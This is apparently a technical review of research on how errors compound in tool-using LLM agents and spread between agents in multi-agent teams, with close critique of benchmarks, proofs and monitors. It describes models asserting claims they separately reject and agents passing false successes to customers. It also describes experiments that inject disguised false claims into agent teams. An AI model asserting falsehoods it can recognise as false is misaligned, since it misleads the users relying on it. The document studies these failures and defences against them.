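An agent can't reasonably be expected to notice an error if nothing it has seen contradicts the result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) examines this with simulated airline and shop tasks. In one fault, the agent asks to change a flight and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. If the agent tells the customer that the change went through and only then checks the reservation, it has passed on a false claim that it had no evidence against. If it checks first and still tells the customer that the change went through, it has disregarded evidence in its context.

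In 44 of 1,191 runs with injected faults, the agent relied on the false information and also saw contradicting evidence at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Counting all 44 as failures to heed a contradiction would overstate the number of such failures by a factor of more than two.

The same distinction applies to Kraishan's 58.8%. Some corrupted values were contradictory, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, but a number changed by a fifth may not conflict with anything. The rate therefore includes both errors that a careful agent could have caught from its context and errors, like the old population figure, that it could have caught only by making another query.

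### One wrong argument

A working tool can also return a wrong result if the agent sends it the wrong argument. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) introduced AgentProp-Bench to measure how often this leads to a wrong final answer. The test software replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with another valid one before the call ran. For example, it changed a request for the weather in London to a request for the weather in Manchester.

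The paper reported that such an error led to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62 (0.46 to 0.73 across models). It also separated rejection, in which a bad argument never takes effect, from recovery, in which it takes effect but the agent still answers correctly. Rejection and recovery rates had almost no correlation across nine models (0.126), and the paper concluded that they were independent capabilities. However, nine models are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

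The estimate of 0.62 depended on weak automatic judges. One method marked an answer correct if it shared certain text with a reference answer, and its agreement with human labels was no better than chance (kappa 0.049). A majority vote of three language models agreed moderately with the human labels (kappa 0.432) but was too strict, accepting 25 of 100 answers where the human accepted 38. The probability was 0.78 based on this vote. The paper used those 100 labels to adjust it to 0.62, so the correction for every model depended on one small sample.

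A later version of the paper, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, withdraws both the 0.62 and the claim of independence. The original calculation had mostly selected runs in which the agent's own malformed calls failed, so the injected value seldom reached a tool. "Rejection" largely measured whether an agent called a tool at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash had appeared to reject 95% of bad arguments, but it usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the software ended the run before the call took place. (Logs of executed calls reveal such cases.)

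Scoring rules can produce similar artefacts in other tests of recovery. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) shows that if every call must exactly match a fixed reference run, an agent that has received a wrong value cannot produce the later reference values. The scoring rule therefore determines the measured recovery, whatever the agent does.

Gurram replaced the estimate with a paired comparison, in which the same model attempted the same task with and without the wrong argument. A program checked the tools called, the arguments used, the resulting state and whether the answer's values came from the right results. Over 1,085 pairs and seven models, the wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the 376 pairs in which the run with the wrong argument made at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It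 was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call with the right argument.

The comparison also shows that a poor judge can hide much of the effect. On the same pairs, a vote of three language models showed an increase of only 2.5 points, because about two thirds of the answers were voted wrong even without the injected error. The text-matching method showed a decrease, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference. The tested models are all fairly old, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and the tools were simulated, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

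The original paper had also tested a monitor that ran alongside the agent. It checked for tool errors, expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning, and numbers in the answer that no tool had returned. The monitor worked by withholding answers, and a withheld answer did not count as wrong. The share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% on GPT-4o-mini but hardly changed on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The monitor withheld a third of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%, so the method of selecting answers accounts for only about 4 of the 23 points. That advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the runs with the stricter program.

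The monitor's error check did not detect wrong but valid arguments. It flagged 3.2% of runs that contained one and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. This is because requesting the weather for the wrong city, such as Manchester, causes no error. Gurram suggests comparing the argument the tool received with the city named in the user's request. That would catch a substituted city but not an outdated figure.

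## How do errors accumulate over the steps of one task?

In Gurram's paired runs, one wrong argument often spoiled an answer. An agent has many more chances to make such an error in a long task. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*, the usual estimate is that all of them succeed with probability *s*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then complete 100 steps without an error in about 37% of runs.

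If each step succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of completing *n* steps without error is *sⁿ*, provided that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout and that errors are never repaired. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for *n* to find the longest task a model can complete with a given success rate. For a success rate of 50%, the length is ln 0.5 / ln *s*, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

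In one set of tests, 2025 models had to look up and add a list of numbers in a single answer. The longest list that GPT-5 could sum correctly at least 80% of the time had 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If every step had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900.

### Whether the error rate stays the same

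*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success, so 80% would become 64%. Ord later withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

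*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing success rates on short and long tasks can't show that an agent's error rate per step falls during a task, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half a constant 5%. The average at the first step is 2.55%. After 50 steps, the agent has failed at nearly all the harder tasks, so the tasks still running are mostly easy and the average has fallen to about 0.5%, even though the rate within each task hasn't changed. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a real fall in the error rate from this change in the mix of tasks.

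### When later steps repair errors

Adding repair changes the result far more. Suppose a correct state turns wrong with probability 0.02 at each step, and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability 0.18. If *w* is the share of runs in a wrong state, the share one step later is

*w*′ = 0.02 × (1 − *w*) + 0.82 × *w*

If each step has a 2% chance of making a correct run go wrong and an 18% chance of repairing a wrong one, the share of wrong runs settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 10%. At that point, as many runs recover as go wrong at each step. Without repair, 87% of runs would be wrong after 100 steps.

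Even when errors can be repaired, 87% of runs contain at least one error during those 100 steps, but most have recovered by the end. Recovery helps little if a step has lasting effects. If an agent emails the wrong population figure at step 40 and finds the right one at step 60, it cannot take back the email or undo another agent's use of the wrong figure.

The formula without repair suits tasks in which each step builds on the last and nothing prompts the agent to check earlier steps, such as keeping a running total. Programming is closer to the repair model, because a failed test reveals a fault and the agent can try again. A list of 100 unrelated look-ups fits neither description well. At 99% accuracy, the whole list is correct in only 37% of runs, but on average only one entry is wrong, and an error in one entry does not affect the others.

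Many tasks contain both repairable and irreparable errors. An agent may be able to correct a misread number if it conflicts with a later result, but it has almost no chance of correcting the outdated population of City B, because nothing it sees conflicts with that figure. The last column below assumes that one in ten new errors is irreparable and that the two kinds occur independently.

| Steps | Wrong without repair | Wrong with repair | Wrong if a tenth of errors are irreparable |
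|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 88% |

The last two columns are almost equal after ten steps, so a short test would hardly reveal the irreparable errors, even though they dominate in a long task.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same two-state equation for models that revise an answer over several rounds. Constant probabilities are plausible there because the model sees only its latest answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that the repair rate also has to be weighed against the correct answers that revision makes wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, revising them with the probabilities above makes 18 correct answers wrong and corrects 18 wrong ones, so accuracy doesn't change.

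Measured rates of error repair vary considerably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested repair by altering one step in correct step-by-step answers, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. The model corrected the error in 26.9% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45.3%. In the remaining 27.8%, the error led to a wrong answer, though a simpler, rule-based classification put that share at 43.0%. The model had already answered all these questions correctly, so repair may be rarer on harder questions.

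Which kind of model recovers from failures more often also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares ordinary models with thinking models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, the ordinary models recovered more often.

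Models may also become less likely to repair errors as a task goes on. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra text in the context shortened models' reasoning and made them check their work less often. Inserting a request to check everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy. An agent's context normally grows with every step. If this growth lowered the repair probability from 0.18 to 0.06, the long-run share of wrong states would rise from 10% to 25%.

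### Errors that make further errors more likely

Steps are not independent if an error changes what the model does next. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first error and 5% afterwards. The share of runs with no error in 100 steps is 37%, the same as with a constant 1% rate, because the higher rate applies only to runs that have already gone wrong. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 2.5. This dependence therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a single error.

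*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of how errors accumulate, using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, one about whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and one about whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time, before doing any of the work the question required. ChatGPT answered about 40% correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

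The models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 was prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor, GPT-4 answered that it was not. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers asked only about claims from wrong answers, so a general tendency to reject claims could have raised these figures. Still, lack of knowledge alone does not easily explain why a model would assert something that it then rejects.

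Asking the models to think step by step removed many of the wrong answers, including all of them on the senator questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Reasoning first kept the models from committing to an answer too early, but an early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as a premature answer.

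Agents can repeat a failed action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models became more likely to make a tool call after seeing the same call fail, and more likely still after further failures. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, which suggests that having the call in the context mattered more than the explanation of why it failed.

### Testing models with their own errors

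Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the difficulty of using a long context. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The models were almost perfect when they had only to look up numbers or only to add pairs of them. Multiplying the accuracies of the separate operations would therefore have overestimated how well the models did the whole task.

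To find out why accuracy falls over a long task, Sinha and colleagues replaced the answers in the conversation history with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on them. But even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

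The Qwen3 thinking models, by contrast, were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. The models could safely ignore those answers in this task because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context. An agent sometimes needs its earlier results, and the test covered only one family of thinking models.

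Other remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck the total at each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context, and Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made new mistakes during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest value, but it also removes the information needed to recompute a total that is already wrong.

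Evidence from realistic tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes, but an agent could also do this because it kept facing the same difficulty.

### A wrong value can persist without any new mistake

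Self-conditioning leads to further errors, but a single error can ruin a task even if every later step is correct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows this with a simpler value, a counter that goes up by one at each step. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote the counter, copied a code, added two numbers and reported whether the code had appeared before. It never got the counter wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

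Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers, at about step 100. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong value, and its count was still 10 too high as many as 20 steps later. By the measure Sinha and colleagues used, each of these updates would count as correct. In another 20 runs, a line stating the true count preceded every later record, and the model returned to the correct value within one or two steps.

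Additional text could also cause the initial error. A block of irrelevant text before every record made the counter go wrong in all 20 runs, but had no detectable effect on copying or adding. A list of the codes seen so far, intended to help, reduced errors in recognising repeated codes but also made the counter go wrong in every run. Adding retrieved text to support one part of a task can therefore cause errors in another.

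Giving the counter an exact reminder of the count with every record prevented the errors caused by irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in none when the reminder was added, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed it, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again. The reminder came from test software that knew the true count, and a deployed system would need another source for it.

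A single error rate for a whole task can mislead. In the ledger, errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, while the undisturbed counter made no errors. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, so they are better evidence that a wrong value can persist than of how often this happens.

### A mathematical bound on accumulated errors

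Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, try to prove that errors stay under control over a series of tool calls. They study agents that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. They give every response a distortion score between 0 and 1:

distortion = (1 − λ) × factual mismatch + λ × semantic distance

Distortion combines factual mismatch and semantic distance, and λ sets how much each counts. The factual mismatch is the fraction of all the facts in a response and a reference, by weight, that appear in only one of them. Semantic distance compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Suppose a response contains three of the reference's four facts and one fact that the reference lacks, all equally weighted. Two of the five facts appear in only one text, so the mismatch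 is 2/5 = 0.4. If the semantic distance is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the distortion is 0.25.

The total distortion *D*(*T*) is the sum over *T* steps. After each step, one can revise the forecast of the final total in light of what has happened so far. These forecasts form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. If no single step can change the forecast by more than *c*, a standard result called Azuma's inequality limits how far the final total can exceed its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess is less than

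*c* × √(2*T* ln(1/η))

Fan and colleagues derive *c* = 1 + α/(1 − β*B*), where α limits how strongly one response affects later ones, β is the fraction of that influence that remains after each step, and *B* is the number of later queries a response can affect directly, which is 1 in a simple chain. The expected total grows at most in proportion to *T*, and the excess grows only with √*T*. They conclude that errors cannot grow exponentially.

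However, the scoring already rules that out, because each step adds at most 1, so the total can't exceed *T* even if every response is completely wrong. The bound on the excess is also very loose. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and η = 0.05, it is about 10.6 × √*T*, which gives about 34 for ten steps, when the largest possible total is 10. The bound stays above the largest possible total until about 113 steps, and the longest test had 60. The envelopes drawn around the test results use a much smaller constant, which the theorem doesn't establish.

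In the tests, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B accumulated distortion at a steady rate of about 0.5 per step. The paper also reports that giving more weight to semantic distance reduced distortion by 80%, but this reduction came from changing how distortion was measured and doesn't mean the answers improved. Mistral's total over 30 steps was 27.1 when measured by factual mismatch alone and 5.1 when measured by semantic distance alone.

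The score probably would not detect a false population figure. The main text describes the reference as a set of true facts, but the appendix describes it as an answer generated at low temperature, which makes the model's output less random. In that case, a model that always gave the same wrong answer could score well. The printed rule for extracting facts also selects nouns and adjectives but not numerals, so changing a population from 360,000 to 240,000 would not change the extracted facts. When the researchers corrupted tool outputs at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, Mistral's total rose from 15.89 to 15.93 and 15.96, respectively. They interpret this as robustness, but an insensitive score would produce the same result.

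### The false premise that the proof leaves out

The proof depends on the assumption that influence fades. If two runs are identical until one receives a false figure, their distortion scores *k* steps later must differ by no more than α(β*B*)^(*k*−2). With the values above, the limit after ten steps is 0.7^8, or about 0.06. If the agent keeps using City B's false population, the difference may not shrink at all. Serval's altered counter behaved this way, staying exactly 10 too high while the model continued to count correctly.

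Without this assumption, the √*T* limit can fail. Suppose each of 100 steps has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and each wrong step adds 1 to the total distortion. The average total is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Now suppose instead that a run has a 10% chance of starting from a false premise that makes every step wrong. The average is still 10, but nine runs in ten total 0 and one totals 100. The standard deviation is 30, and it grows in proportion to *T*. Average distortion grows linearly in both cases, so the straight lines in the tests are consistent with either.

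The paper's advice to re-ground about every nine steps by returning to an authoritative source relies on the same assumption. An influence that is multiplied by 0.7 at each step falls below 5% of its original size after nine steps, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.7 ≈ 8.4. Fan and colleagues chose 0.7 as the probability that a query would depend on earlier ones, then estimated a decay rate of 0.68 to 0.71 from the results. They did not compare different intervals for re-grounding.

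Following the rule also means re-grounding less often when errors last longer. The interval is 29 steps with β = 0.9, 149 steps with β = 0.98, and infinite for a premise that never fades. The calculation gives the time an error takes to fade by itself, not the time when a correction would help most.

Even frequent re-grounding works only if the source supplies the correct value. The proof assumes that re-grounding removes every difference between the two runs, but an agent that searches again for City B's population may find the same outdated page and start the next nine steps with 240,000.

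## How do errors pass to other agents and into later tasks?

So far, City B's false population has stayed in one agent's context, but it can spread in two ways. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, and one agent's message becomes part of another's context, where it serves as a premise. A system with memory can also store a conclusion and retrieve it in a later task.

Suppose the agent that compared the two cities sends the message "City B has 3.75 beds per 1,000 people and City A has 3.0", and a second agent uses it to draft a plan for a new hospital in City A. The message omits the population, the page it came from and the fact that the page had no date. The first agent could have reread the page, but the second has only two ratios that look like finished results. A saved note omits the same details and lasts longer, so it will still show City B ahead if someone corrects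 the web page next month.

### A model of spread between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the first route with a model similar to those used for epidemics. (They are not the Xie and colleagues who tested fluent counter-evidence in 2023.) The model follows one false claim through rounds of messages. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it, or if its conclusion would fail without it. The model needs four quantities:

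- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*.
- *A* is a table of connections, in which *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it does not.
- β is the probability that an agent with the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round.
- δ is the probability that an agent with the claim drops it in one round, for whatever reason.

If agent *i* reads agent *j*, the claim passes along that link with probability β*s*ⱼ(*t*), so it fails to pass with probability 1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*). If the links work independently, the probability that it fails on all of them is the product of these terms. One minus that product is the probability that at least one link succeeds. An agent without the claim can adopt it in this way, and an agent with the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ, which gives

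*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Early on, all the probabilities are small. The product is then close to 1 minus the sum of its small terms, and 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*) is close to 1, so the equation simplifies to

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) ≈ (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + β Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*)

The sum makes the probabilities grow at a rate that depends on the connections. The largest eigenvalue of *A* in absolute value, written ρ(*A*), measures this effect. It is the factor by which *A* multiplies the overall level of adoption once the pattern has settled. Each round therefore multiplies adoption by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), so the claim spreads at first if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ.

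In a fully connected group of six, every agent reads the other five. If all six have the same probability of adoption, the sum is five times that probability, so ρ(*A*) is 5. If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, a single agent with the claim keeps it with probability 0.7 and passes it to each of the other five with probability 0.1, so after one round an average of 0.7 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.2 agents have it. The claim spreads even though each agent is three times as likely to drop it as to pass it to any one reader. With β = 0.05, the average is 0.95 and the claim tends to die out.

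The criterion applies only to the start of adoption. In the full equation with β = 0.1, adoption levels off at about 36% because corrections balance new adoptions.

### A chain the criterion misses

Suppose the six agents form a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. Multiplying by *A* moves an error one place along the chain, and after six multiplications no error is left. All the eigenvalues are therefore 0, so ρ(*A*) is 0 and βρ(*A*) can never exceed δ, however readily the agents pass the claim on.

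An error can still travel the whole chain. If each of the five hand-overs succeeds with probability 0.92, the claim reaches the sixth agent in about 66% of runs (0.92⁵). The eigenvalue ρ(*A*) measures growth that can continue round after round, which requires a loop that returns the claim to an earlier agent. If the first agent also read the last one's output, ρ(*A*) would rise from 0 to 1, but the error's first pass along the chain would be the same.

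This is a serious gap because many compound systems are chains: one agent searches, another analyses and a third writes the answer. The user sees only the last agent's output, so an error passed on just once can still mislead them.

### What the fitted values measure

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one agent in a group of five and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four structures, three of which are shown in the table. The eigenvalues and products follow from the connections Xie and colleagues describe.

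| Connections | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with messages both ways between a hub and four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |

The chain reached 92% although the criterion predicts no growth. The fitted curves closely followed all three measured curves, but this is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusted two values to match four points. Each fit also gave every agent the same starting probability, so it tracked the group's average rather than the codeword's position.

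A codeword has no meaning, so an agent has no reason to reject it. The low δ shows that agents seldom stop repeating a harmless string, but it is weak evidence of how often they correct a false population figure. β seems to depend on how the agents are connected as well as on how readily they accept a claim, because it ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 when the connections changed. So a value measured in one team can't predict the spread in another with a different structure.

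Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs with injected false claims. In these runs, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985, depending on the software, and δ never exceeded 0.02. The model fitted them much less closely, with predicted and measured adoption typically differing by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the codeword in the star and the chain.

### Which false claims spread

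The researchers tested false claims on teams of agents built with six software frameworks. In one experiment, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that started the work. In five frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

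For most combinations of framework and task, a false claim in an ordinary, plainly worded message almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where 46.7% of final results contained the claim. When the researchers disguised the claim, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

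So the same teams could resist a false claim or adopt it almost without exception, depending on how it entered. City B's false population falls somewhere between the claims tested in these experiments. It lacks the authority of an instruction, but it arrives as the result the next agent was waiting for, in the expected format, rather than as an unexplained assertion. Neither experiment measured how often such a result spreads.

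How far a claim spreads also depends on which agent receives it first. In the two frameworks with a star structure, a claim given to the hub reached all the agents. A claim given to another agent reached 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. ρ(*A*) is the same whichever agent receives the claim first, so the researchers explain the difference by the corresponding eigenvector, which weights each agent by its influence.

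The eigenvector correctly gives the hub more weight, but it explains only a small part of the difference. In a star with one hub and three other agents, the hub's weight is about 1.7 (√3) times that of each other agent, while the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The model uses the same β for every link, but a more likely explanation is that the links differ, because workers tend to follow a coordinator's directions, while a coordinator selects from what the workers send back.

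Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to reverse as work accumulates. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth messages, 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds, respectively, already contained the error. This count measures how much work needs checking, but it doesn't show that the error is harder to reverse, because it would rise with delay even if every correction succeeded at once.

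### Tracing claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a software layer that intercepts the messages between agents and splits each one into separate claims. It records the claims in a graph, with links showing which claims support or contradict each other, and marks the claims it has confirmed. A new claim that follows from confirmed ones passes through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.

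Many claims neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them. The layer has three modes for handling these claims. The speed mode passes them on labeled as uncertain, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as coordinators, and the strict mode checks them all. The checks use GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

The table compares the three modes against agents that review their own messages and against two existing safeguards. AGrail checks whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks which agent may act next.

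| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Usable result free of the false claim | Tokens used per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Tracing, speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Tracing, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Tracing, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

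The two existing safeguards kept most final results free of the false claim, but largely by preventing the team from finishing. The tracing layer let the team finish much more often, probably because it can remove one claim and pass on the rest of the message.

The paper reports that the protection prevented final adoption in at least 89% of runs, but 89% is the speed mode's average over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the claim. The lowest of the nine results was 58.3%, in LangGraph. A third of the runs used plainly worded claims, which seldom spread even without protection. Without those runs, the averages are about 86% for the speed mode, 90% for the balanced mode and 93% for the strict mode.

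Most of the layer's benefit depended on blocking claims. When the researchers let the layer check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without the layer. The check-only version also used more tokens than any other in this comparison.

For the hospital question, the layer would help only if it had a better source. The speed mode would label 240,000 and pass it on, because it doesn't contradict anything the team has confirmed. The strict mode would catch the error if the knowledge base held the newer population. If the layer had already confirmed 240,000 from the old page, it would treat the correct figure, 360,000, as a contradiction and send it back for rewriting.

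### Adding up the paths

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how strongly a team of agents will react to an error before the team is run. The method, called REPA, starts from the behaviour of single agents and avoids the difficulty with chains by adding up the paths an error can take.

Suppose a researcher agent sends its findings to an analyst and a writer, and the writer also reads the analyst's report. Each unit of change in the researcher's output changes the analyst's output by 0.8 and directly changes the writer's by 0.3. Each unit of change in the analyst's output changes the writer's by 0.5. If the researcher's output changes by 1, the writer's therefore changes by 0.3 directly and by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the analyst, or 0.7 in total.

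For a larger team, a matrix *W* holds the strengths of all the direct links. Multiplying it by itself gives the strengths of all the paths with two links, and so on, so the total effect of every path is

*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

Here *I* is the change in an agent's own output, and *L* is the number of links in the longest path. If agents exchange several rounds of feedback, REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate point in the network. An error can then move only forward in time, so the sum ends and the largest eigenvalue of *W* is always 0, whether the team is a chain or a fully connected group.

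To estimate the links, Yu and colleagues ran each task with and without an injected error. A language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs on four scales: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance. Each link is therefore a small table of weights. REPA fits one set of weights for how incoming changes combine in an agent's input and another for how the agent turns its input into an output. For a new case, it needs only the size of the initial change and the structure of the team.

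Using three Qwen models, the researchers tested six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a fixed number of feedback rounds and a fully connected group. REPA's predicted ranking of the conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct regression, which predicted the final change from the initial one without data on the agents in between, reached 0.47.

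REPA was hardly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the effect. On scales from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test over ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. The method predicts only how much the text changes, not whether the answer is wrong. A developer could use such predictions to compare two team structures, but not to estimate how often either would fail.

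Adding up paths may not explain the whole gap between 0.84 and 0.47. In some runs the error went to every agent that read the shared task input, and in others it went to only one. REPA's equations accounted for this difference, but the direct regression used the same coefficients for both cases. A regression with separate coefficients for each case would have been a fairer comparison. The scoring was also not fully blind, because the scoring model received information about the injected error, though it was instructed not to use it as evidence.

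Accuracy fell much more when every agent received the error than when only one did. On HotpotQA, a factual error in the shared input lowered the average accuracy of the six workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The old page on City B is therefore likely to do more harm if a search component gives it to every agent than if one agent finds it alone, because in the first case no agent has a different figure.

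Yu and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to find an agent they had disabled. It identified the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked only for the largest local change. But the disabled agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer, which is far easier to recognise than a plausible false figure.

### Do independent agents multiply errors by 17?

The best-known figures for how errors spread in teams of agents come from *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog (Kim and Liu, 2026). The post defined error amplification as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". It reported that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator.

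These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates. In the revised version of the underlying study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

A simple bound leads to the same conclusion. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a team of *n* agents that each fail independently with probability *p*, where the team fails if any agent's error reaches the final output. The team's failure probability is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *n* times the rate for one agent. With four agents and *p* = 0.1, it is 34%, or 3.4 times the rate for one agent. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but the teams in Google's main comparison had no more than four. *Biological Motifs* still cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures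 next to its bound.

The revised study defines two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, reported as about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the trace-level factor, which uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

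| Team | Trace-level factor | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

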